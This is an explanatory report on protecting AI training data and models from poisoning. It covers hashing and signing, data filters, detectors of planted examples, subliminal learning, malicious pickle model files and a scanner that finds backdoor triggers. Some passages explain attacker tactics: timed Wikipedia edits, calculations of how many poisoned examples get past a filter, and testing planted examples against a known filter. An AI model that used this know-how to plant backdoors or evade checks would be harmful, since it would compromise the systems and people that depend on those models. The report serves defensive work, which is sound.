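Hashing a dataset once takes little time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model. At that speed, hashing 10,000 fine-tuning examples of 4,000 characters each would take about a tenth of a second. Hashing the 200 billion tokens that Thomson was trained on would take about 40 minutes, assuming four characters per token, which is far less time than training on them takes.

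If an organisation checks the files only once, someone could alter them after the check but before the training system reads them. Checking the data every time a machine loads it closes this gap but can slow training. Gan and Ghodsi at Purdue University built Sentry to speed up these checks by computing the hashes on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

Training software usually shuffles the examples, but the result of a Merkle tree depends on their order. For datasets, Sentry therefore adds the hashes together:

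F = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) (mod q)

Here F is the fingerprint, h(x) is the hash of one example, treated as a row of numbers, and q limits the size of each number in the total. The sum is the same whatever order the examples are in. When the team adds or removes an example, it only has to add or subtract that example's hash.

Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With Sentry, the checks took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the images, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. For the texts, they took 5%, compared with 76%. The stored hashes made the datasets 5% to 6.5% larger. Sentry also hashed models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, it was only up to about 52 times as fast, on a data-centre GPU, because many ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

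The largest model in these tests had 1.6 billion parameters, about 1/250 as many as the larger Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from. Sentry also works only with NVIDIA's GPUs. It can't finish checking the dataset until its total includes the last example, and by then the model has trained on every example once. A team that found a mismatch would have to discard that training run.

Atlas, a system from Intel Labs (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), automates the chain of attestations. It is designed for organisations that send their data to an outside training service and do not want to rely on that service's claims. The training software runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that protects its contents from the machine's operator and can produce signed evidence of which software is running. Atlas hashes all inputs and outputs of each step,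 signs these hashes together with those of earlier attestations, and adds the signed record to a log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. Anyone with access to the log can trace a model's history.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. If the same were true of the Thomson model, whose final training run cost under $450,000, the extra cost would be less than $36,000. However, Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of much smaller model, and say they still need to run more extensive benchmarks. They also describe gaps in GPU attestation.

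Two of the same researchers then moved the hashing itself to GPUs. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, but they publish no table of timings to support it, and their figures for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They say an ordinary processor can take several minutes to check one 100-gigabyte model, but their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes works out at 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The part of the design that would use trusted hardware to prove the GPU check ran correctly depends on Intel features that were not yet available.

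None of the three papers names an organisation that uses its system outside research, though simpler signing tools are already in use. Spoczynski and Melara say their system is ready for production, but an organisation that wanted to adopt it would have to test its speed and security itself.

### How IBM signs Granite

IBM publishes digital signatures with its Granite models so that anyone who downloads a model can check that the files are the ones IBM released. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions for two methods. Official guidance also recommends digital signatures.

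To verify Granite 5.0 and later models, the user downloads a root certificate from DigiCert, a company that vouches for the owners of digital keys. A free tool hashes the model files and checks them against the signature and its chain of certificates. The tool also prints the certificates' fingerprints, which the user compares with those on IBM's website. An attacker who replaced both the model and its signature on the download site would still have to obtain IBM's signing key or change IBM's instructions.

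For version 4.2 and earlier, IBM used Sigstore, an open signing system that links a signature to an online identity. The user tells the tool to accept only signatures from a particular IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's login service. A user who leaves out this requirement or enters the wrong address could mistake a stranger's valid signature for IBM's.

IBM describes model signing as experimental and warns that future changes may break existing procedures. The signature also gives no protection to organisations that download Granite without running the verification tool.

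IBM's signature no longer matches once an organisation changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it. The organisation then has to sign the new version itself, ideally with an attestation that names the Granite version it started from. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small additional file called an adapter. The organisation then needs to verify both files and record which adapter belongs to which model, since a tampered adapter can change the behaviour of a genuine base model.

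### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that data has not changed since someone signed it, but it does not show that the data was clean at the time. If an employee of the insurer relabels 25 claims before the team computes the first hash, every later check will succeed. The same is true if a supplier signs a delivery without knowing that it contains poisoned examples.

Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on Wikipedia that hashes could not stop. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and many language datasets use these copies. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given page. If the attacker edits the page just before then, the false text enters the copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. A hash of that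 copy would still match for everyone who downloaded it. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in a random order, or waiting until trusted moderators have had time to undo bad edits. Either change would have to come before anyone signs the copy.

Signatures still help when the data turns out to be bad. If each supplier signs its deliveries, the insurer can show which supplier's files contained the false claims and look for other files from the same source. To find such claims before training, it has to examine the content with filters.

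It is also hard to prove which data produced a particular set of weights. An auditor can check how duplicates were removed by rerunning the same script on the same files and comparing the hashes. Repeating a training run would mean paying for it again, and the result would probably not match. Training includes random choices, such as the order of the examples, and different hardware can round numbers differently. These small differences build up, so two runs on the same data can produce models that behave almost identically but have completely different hashes. The weights also contain no list of the documents that shaped them, so an auditor cannot determine the training data by inspecting the model.

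The auditor therefore has to rely on a record made during training. An ordinary signed record shows only that the holder of a key claims to have trained the model on a particular dataset. Trusted hardware can provide stronger evidence by confirming which software ran and which data went in. But large training runs use many GPUs across many machines, and the trusted hardware would have to cover them all. Spoczynski and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. Gan and Ghodsi point out that NVIDIA's recent GPUs can isolate computations, which may help. Spoczynski and Melara conclude that there is currently no efficient way to tie attestations of training data to the resulting models, and that checking the model alone may therefore miss poisoned data.

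Most organisations start from someone else's model, so they cannot attest to the data it was trained on. Thomson Reuters, for example, could attest to every step it carried out after downloading Qwen, but only Alibaba could attest to Qwen's original training data.

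## Filtering training data

Organisations use filters to find bad examples that were already in the data when someone signed it. A filter is a program that removes or alters items according to a fixed rule or a classifier's score. Most filters deal with ordinary problems, such as private information and badly written text, but a few check for signs that someone has planted examples.

### The routine filters

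The Swiss project Apertus has published both its filters and the scripts that rebuild its training data. Researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and several partner institutions trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Most of the text came from public web collections, which other groups had already partly cleaned (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus*).

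The process starts with opt-outs. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers, or automated copying programs, they want to block. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from every year of the data back to 2013, including pages copied before the owner objected. It kept sites that had no such file or had gone offline. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones, and one mathematics collection lost 13.5% of its documents. It doesn't protect against attackers, because they want crawlers to copy their text.

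Developers then remove duplicates. A program typically compares hashes to find identical documents and shared runs of words to find near-copies, then keeps one document from each group. Apertus's main code collection came with duplicates already removed. The team's own tests found that models reproduce repeated text more closely. They gave an 8-billion-parameter test model the start of a passage from its training data and measured how closely it reproduced the next 500 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored about 0.18 for passages it had been trained on once and 0.97 for those it had been trained on 128 times. Removing duplicates also prevents an attacker from filling the data with hundreds of copies of one document, unless they reword each copy.

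To filter out personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers by their format. It replaced each match with a neutral marker and kept the rest of the document. The team did not apply the filter to mathematics and code, where it produced too many false matches. A filter like this misses names and street addresses because they have no fixed format. People can ask for the removal of their data after training. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus*, advises users to apply an output filter that reflects such requests, but the developers have not yet provided one.

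Toxicity has no fixed format either, so the team trained classifiers to recognise it. An existing language model first turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then scored the embedding, with a separate network for each of nine languages. The team trained these networks on public datasets labelled for violence, abuse and several kinds of prejudice. They then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This share is fixed, so it doesn't depend on how much of the collection is toxic.

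The quality filter removes far more. Its classifiers favour well-structured text that is rich in knowledge. In 20 widely used languages, the team kept the best 33% of documents for the earlier stages of training and the best 10% for the later ones. For the multilingual web text, the team applied this filter before the toxicity filter. In the remaining languages, it used neither filter and took random samples of the same proportions, so chance alone determines whether an attacker's text in one of those languages is kept.

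### Passwords and keys

Company data needs another filter, because internal code, support tickets and chat logs often contain passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services. Public web pages contain them too. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. According to the news site The Stack, the search covered 400 terabytes of compressed data from 38.3 million domains and found 11,908 working keys and passwords. Developers had often written them directly into web forms and scripts.

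A secret scanner looks for strings in the formats that particular services use for their keys, and for long strings that look random. It should run on code as well as ordinary documents, unlike Apertus's filter for personal data. Duplicate files make a leak more likely. If a hundred software projects contain the same settings file with a password in it, the model trains on that password a hundred times and becomes much more likely to repeat it to an employee who should not have it.

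Deleting a key from the training set doesn't remove the original, so the company should also cancel the key and issue a new one. Cancelling it also helps protect the training data, since a working key might let an outsider write to the company's data storage.

### A filter for a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered an entire subject, the biology relevant to weapons, out of the training data. They wanted open-weight models with little knowledge of it, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals.

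The team began with a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program searched every training document for these terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then identify which of the rest were actually about the subject.

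The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs. The computing such a filter needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so the percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same data.

For the main part of training, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search flagged, 8.4% of the total. For the last part, it compared the two approaches. The word search alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

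The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, and performed about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens about it. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

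This is good evidence that filters can cheaply remove documents on a known subject. But this subject has its own vocabulary, and nobody had disguised the documents. Missing a few documents probably also matters less when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a whole field.

### Why these filters miss an attacker

Routine filters look for flaws that occur in text without any attack, such as insults, poor grammar or email addresses, and an attacker can avoid these. If someone changed the labels on 25 of the insurer's claims from "doubtful" to "sound", every filter described so far would keep the claims, because they are real, well written and different from one another.

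A quality filter can increase the share of the data that an attacker planted. If it discards two-thirds of the ordinary documents but keeps all of the attacker's polished ones, the attacker's share roughly triples. The number of planted documents stays the same, and for most of the attacks studied so far, that number matters more than the share.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues disclosed that they added a small amount of artificial poison, in the form of planted text, to the Apertus data in the early stages of training to study its effects. An organisation that uses Apertus as its base model should know about this text, although nothing suggests that it is harmful.

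### Looking for examples that stand out

Some filters look for examples that differ from the rest of the dataset. *TuneAhead* (2026) gives a simple version, intended as a general check on data quality. It computes an embedding e for each example and the average embedding μ, then flags an example if

‖e − μ‖ > 3σ

The left side is the example's distance from the average, and σ is the typical distance (the root mean square) across the dataset. A document in the wrong language or on an unrelated subject might exceed this limit, but a real claim with a false label would not, because it resembles the other claims. The rule also fails against a large group of planted examples, because they increase σ and no more than a ninth of a dataset can lie beyond 3σ.

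More elaborate methods examine a model's internal activity. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested two of them on 1,200 pairs of task descriptions and Python code. The poisoned pairs had no trigger, and their code worked but contained a security flaw. Both methods train a model on the suspect data and record its internal activity for each example. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which this activity varies most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups and treats one as suspect.

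Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked well. When 60 examples were poisoned, spectral signatures found at most 28% of them. Activation clustering was erratic, and one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples in data with no poison. Improta also ran Semgrep, a free program that searches code for known security flaws. It found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Semgrep did best of the three, but it works only on code. The models were also small by current standards, with around 220 million parameters in two of the three cases. Better models might separate poisoned examples from clean ones more clearly.

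Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, report much better results with a method that judges each example separately. It calculates the gradient, which is the change that the example would make to the model's weights during training. It then measures how widely this change spreads across its 16 strongest directions:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

Here each p is one direction's share of the total. H is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores higher because it teaches the model the normal task and the planted response at once. The method looks for a gap between the low and high scores and removes every example above it.

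In tests on four question-and-answer datasets using Llama 2, an older open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The trained models never showed the planted behaviour. On clean data, the method kept 97% of the examples on average, while two clustering methods kept 73% and 79%. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 3 to 8 minutes for 10,000 examples.

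These results probably overstate how well the filter would work against other attacks. Every poisoned answer ended by telling the user to click on a malicious link, which a plain text search would also find. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by mixing in more of the correct answer, and the filter still caught every poisoned answer, but the answers still contained the link. They did not test false labels like those in the insurer's claims.

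### Comparing with a trusted set

An organisation that has checked some examples carefully can compare the rest with them. Many such methods need hundreds or thousands of examples known to be clean, and errors in that clean set can make them unreliable. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than random guessing.

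SAGE, published in October 2026, needs far fewer examples, but some of them must be confirmed poison. In the main test, Han and colleagues used 22 images, made up of two clean ones from each of ten categories and two poisoned ones. They had already trained a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. SAGE uses this network to compare every other image with the 22 and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

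g = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 checked images. For each one, sⱼ is its similarity to the new image, and gⱼ is 1 if the checked image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the new image if g is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, and a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image then counts about 13 times as much as each clean one, g is 0.57, and SAGE removes the new image. If the similarity to the clean images were 0.8, g would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the new image.

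The tests used two standard image collections. In the first, which had 50,000 images, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average while removing no more than 2% of the data. This reduced the attacks' success rate to at most 5%, whereas most of them succeeded in at least 75% of trials without a defence. In the second, which had 100,000 images, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. SAGE was less effective against attacks that used a trigger. These succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time with SAGE.

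The choice of clean examples also mattered. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the examples evenly across the categories, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked them at random.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images and say that other kinds of data would need separate tests. SAGE also needs confirmed examples of poisoned data from the same attack, which most organisations don't have. The approach may therefore be most useful once an organisation has found some. For example, if the insurer's investigators found two claims with false labels, a similar tool could help them look for more.

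### Language models as judges

A language model can also read each example and decide whether it looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on poisoned data from an earlier benchmark, in which a strange trigger word appeared. The model first read 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then checked every example for those themes. It caught all the examples with the trigger word and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. A simple count of unusually frequent words did better, with no false alarms.

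*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much worse result. The test data consisted of 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. A judge assessed each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities, and three outlier detectors examined the questions and answers, separately and together. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

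The table compares the methods for which detection rates and false alarms are both available. The tests used different data and attacks, so the table cannot show which method is best.

| Method | Tested by | Data | Poison found | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Improta | 1,200 code examples, 60 poisoned | 28% at best | About 9% |
| Search for security flaws | Improta | The same | 58% | 7% |
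| Gradients | Zhao and colleagues | 3,401 to 5,000 questions and answers, 10% poisoned | 100% | 0.1–11%, measured on clean data |
| Trusted set | Han and colleagues | 50,000 images, 500 poisoned | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% |
| Trusted set | Han and colleagues | 100,000 images, 250 poisoned | 50% | 0.06% |
| Language model as judge | Draganov and colleagues | Text with a strange trigger word | 100% | 6% |

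### One filter and a million examples

When planted examples are rare, most of the examples flagged by even a good filter are harmless. Suppose an attacker planted 250 of the 1,000,000 examples in a dataset. The filter catches 95% of the planted examples and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

- Planted examples flagged: 0.95 × 250 = 237.5, or about 238
- Harmless examples flagged: 0.01 × 999,750 = 9,997.5
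- Total flagged: 10,235
- Planted examples missed: 0.05 × 250 = 12.5, or about 12

Only about one flagged item in 43 is planted. Reviewing each item for a minute would take about 170 hours, and the reviewer might still not recognise the planted ones. The number of flagged items doesn't reveal the attack either, because the filter would flag about 10,000 items in a clean dataset. The organisation could instead delete everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the clean data often does little harm, unless the filter tends to remove rare but important cases.

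In general, if an attacker plants P examples and the filter catches a share r of them, the number that survive is

S = (1 − r) × P

The false positive rate, which does not appear in this formula, determines how much data the filter removes by mistake, and so how strict a filter the organisation can accept.

An attack that needs k examples fails if fewer than k survive the filter, so if the filter removes a fraction r of the planted examples, the attacker has to plant at least k / (1 − r). The next table applies this formula to the numbers from the earlier experiments. With the filter above, about 12 of the 250 planted examples survive, which is too few for any of these attacks.

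| Share of planted examples caught | Classifier that passes malicious inputs | Switch to German | Gibberish | Theft of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 90 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 180 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 500 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 2,500 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

Small datasets are easier to protect. If an attacker planted 90 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, the same filter would flag about 185 items, 86 of them planted, and a person could check them all in an afternoon. To get 90 past the filter, the attacker would need to plant 1,800, which is hard to hide in a dataset of that size.

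Some attacks depend instead on what share of the data is poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, poisoned pairs of better and worse answers had to make up about 5% of the data. To reach that share after this filter, an attacker would have to poison about 51% of the original pairs.

These calculations assume that the filter catches 95% of whatever the attacker plants. But the planted examples in one attack usually resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who knows which filter the organisation uses can also test examples against it before planting them. Adding a second filter may help less than expected, because examples that resemble each other may get past both. Two filters that each catch 80% would leave 10 of 250 planted examples if their mistakes were unrelated, but 50 if both missed the same ones.

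### Eleven defences against one kind of poison

The test with the strange trigger word was a check on the defences that Draganov and colleagues used in their main experiment, first published in February 2026. There they tried 11 ways of cleaning a poisoned fine-tuning dataset:

- removing 10% of the examples at random, as a baseline
- two versions of the word count
- two versions of the language-model judge
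- having another model rewrite every answer
- four methods that look for outliers or clusters in embeddings
- a classifier trained on samples of the poison itself

Some of these had advantages no real defender would have. For instance, one judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

The poisoning survived all of these defences in most tests, and neither the word counts nor the judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. At that rate, an attacker needs only about 6% more examples than without a filter. The basic word count and judge also flagged about 4% and 8% of clean data respectively, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned. The specially trained classifier was the most successful defence, but it stopped only one of the four attacks it faced.

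This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. In the main tests every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the outlier methods had no clean majority to compare with. The attack's success also depended more on the poisoned share of the data than on the number of poisoned examples, unlike the attacks in the near-constant-number study. An attacker who can plant only 90 examples among 10,000 may therefore gain little from this method. Someone who supplies a whole dataset, such as a contractor or the publisher of a popular collection, could use it much more effectively.

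### Traits that no reader would see

Data can also pass on unwanted traits when no attacker is involved. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's output can acquire traits that no reader would see in that output, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a model that favoured owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those lists, then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. A filter that looks for references to owls would find nothing to remove from the lists.

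The effect seems to require that both models come from the same base model. It almost disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. Many companies now use one model to write training examples for another, and the effect could occur when a company uses its current custom model to write examples for the next version and keeps the same base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile in other ways too. It appeared only when they trained an adapter rather than all of the model's weights, and only when the adapter was neither too small nor too large.

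The prompt also mattered. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so up to 50.4% of the time with the same opening instructions used in training, but only about 13% of the time without them.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on traits between models. That is somewhat reassuring, but many companies train adapters because they are cheaper, and they usually keep the same opening instructions in training and use. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact method is not public.

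Using a different base model to write the examples is an easy precaution against this effect. It does not protect against all deliberate poisoning, since the attack that Draganov and colleagues studied worked across several model families.

### What filters still achieve

Filters still have some use. Draganov and colleagues accept that simple measures such as judges may stop other attacks, and their tests with the trigger word support this. An attacker without much skill may well use a strange trigger or paste the same text many times, and simple filters can catch both.

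Filters also force attackers to plant more data. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of planted web comments survived filtering, so an attacker would have to post about 18 times as many to get the same number into the training data as without filters. Automated tools can post that many comments on the open web, but an employee who has to alter 18 times as many company records is much more likely to be caught.

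Filters also limit what an attacker can write, though this may not weaken the attack. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in AI agents worked best when the trigger was ordinary text, which filters are also least likely to detect.

### What a small team can check by hand

A team with a few hundred examples can read all of them. The classifier that Lelle poisoned had a training set of 546 examples, which one person could read in about nine hours at a minute each. Reading 10,000 examples would take a month, so the team has to choose which ones to read.

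Hernández-Cano and colleagues also manually inspected data for the later stages of Apertus's training, looking for invented facts, incoherent or overlong answers, and repeated patterns. They preferred mathematics and code examples with verified solutions. A small team can do the same, and can check any code with a free program such as Semgrep. In Improta's test, Semgrep flagged 115 of 1,200 examples for a closer look, and 35 of those were poisoned.

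A team can often learn more by counting what is in a dataset than by reading it. A short script can list the words, links and phrases that have become more common since the last version of the dataset, or that appear in only one supplier's delivery. For labelled data, the team can compare the labels across groups.

Suppose 85% of all the insurer's claims are sound, but one repair shop has 90 claims, all labelled "sound". The chance of this for a typical shop is 0.85⁹⁰, or about one in two million. The shop might be unusually honest, so the team should reinvestigate some of its claims before drawing a conclusion. If the shop had only 10 claims, the chance would be about one in five, and the same pattern would be only weak evidence of a problem.

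Some planted examples will look normal to any reader. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the images that an attacker had altered subtly without changing the label. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot them.

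## Checking the base model and the finished model

An organisation can check every example in its own training data and still release a compromised model, because the base model it builds on may already be compromised. It usually can't see the base model's training data, and inspecting the model itself reveals little. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that people can work out what a script does by reading it, but a model's behaviour lies in learned numbers that nobody can read in this way.

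A downloaded model file may contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it, or the model's weights may contain a backdoor. Microsoft treats malicious code as ordinary malware, for which security tools already exist, and considers backdoors harder to detect.

Malicious code in a model file runs with the same permissions as the program that opened the file, so on a training server it could also copy or rewrite the training data.

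### Files that run code when opened

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, saves weights this way by default. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program for rebuilding the saved object. Some of its instructions fetch a Python function by name, and others run that function on given inputs. A normal file uses these instructions to rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can write a file that names a function for running system commands, and Python will run it before the model has finished loading.

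The SafeTensors format prevents this by storing only the values of the weights, with no instructions to run. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, released the format in 2022. However, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the site's popular repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025. Developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a team also has to make sure its software opens the SafeTensors file.

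PyTorch can also restrict pickle files to a short list of approved functions, and has done so by default since version 2.6. This blocks files that call system commands, but also some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that used functions outside the list. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, and their users may not realise this.

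Neither measure covers scripts that come with a model. Developers of models with unusual designs often include Python code that the model needs in order to run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The code runs if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, even when the weights are in SafeTensors. Siddiq and colleagues also ran several model-file scanners on these repositories. The scanners mainly inspect the model files, so they reported nothing in the scripts that run during loading.

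### What file scanners catch

Most file scanners read a model file without running it and compare the functions it would call with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face says in its *Malware Scanning* documentation that it scans every file for malware at each update. It also displays the functions that a pickle file imports so that users can judge them. A list can't reliably identify malicious files, because harmless models sometimes use functions on it and attackers can look for dangerous functions that are missing from it.

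Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared four of these scanners with ModelShield, a tool they built. ModelShield loads and runs each model in isolation, records its requests to the operating system, and looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. Ali and Case used it to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those.

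The table compares the tools on those 41 models and on an older test set of known malicious and harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious uploads found (of 41) | Known malicious models found (of 84) | Harmless models wrongly flagged (of 252) | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
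| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 | 2.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 | 12.3 seconds |

The first column of results favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield had found. On the older set, ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. Of these, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and several others needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. ModelShield could likewise miss code that waits for a certain date or input. Fickling's results vary so much because it handled plain pickle files well but could not read PyTorch's packaged files.

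False alarms are a problem here too. On a subset of 10,000 uploads, the four file scanners together flagged 565 models, and Ali and Case confirmed that eight of them, about one in 71, were malicious. ModelShield had found five of the eight.

Checking the file size would have exposed one of the worst cases. A Hugging Face repository was described as holding a Qwen model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It contained a command that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that opened it. After three days, it had 108 downloads and the site's scanners had not flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of receiving a report from Ali and Case.

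### How flagged models spread

Warnings about a model help only if developers act on them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe in its public database by January 2026. They searched for the models' names in public GitHub code and in applications hosted by Hugging Face, and used model descriptions to find other models built on them.

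| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from those repositories | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and only four of these had moved to the SafeTensors file format. An organisation that downloaded one of the other 20 could get the unsafe format without seeing the warning on the original model.

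Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how developers loaded the flagged models. They used software to extract the most common code patterns around each model's name in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. None of the patterns included a check of the model's identity or integrity, such as comparing a hash. Where the code did check a condition before loading a model, the condition was practical, such as whether a copy already existed on the computer.

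This suggests that such checks are rare in public code, though some organisations may still perform them. The software extracted only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects. A company may also verify a model when it first downloads it, outside the code that loads it.

The spread of the models also overstates the danger, because a flagged model is not necessarily malicious and a mention in code doesn't mean that anyone runs it. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for software tests. Nguyen and colleagues did find 533 places where code loaded a flagged file without using the available protection, or through a function that offered none. But they counted code as unprotected if it didn't explicitly turn on PyTorch's restriction, even though newer versions turn it on by default.

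### Microsoft's search for backdoors

A file scanner can't find a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model needs no malicious code. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method of looking for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily.

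The scanner first tries to extract those examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates text that might follow. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that most often closely matched these outputs all contained the trigger.

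The outputs also contain a lot of ordinary text, so the scanner has to isolate possible triggers. It groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Finally, it takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger:

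- **Attention (A).** Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so little attention flows from the question to the trigger.
- **Entropy (E).** Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. With 100 equally likely words it is about 4.6, and with one word at 99% it is about 0.1. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes entropy fall sharply.
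- **Divergence (D).** The scanner records the model's normal answer to the question, then measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer with the candidate in front. A real trigger makes the normal answer much less likely, which lowers D.

It combines them into one score:

L = average over the questions of (γA + δE + ζD)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

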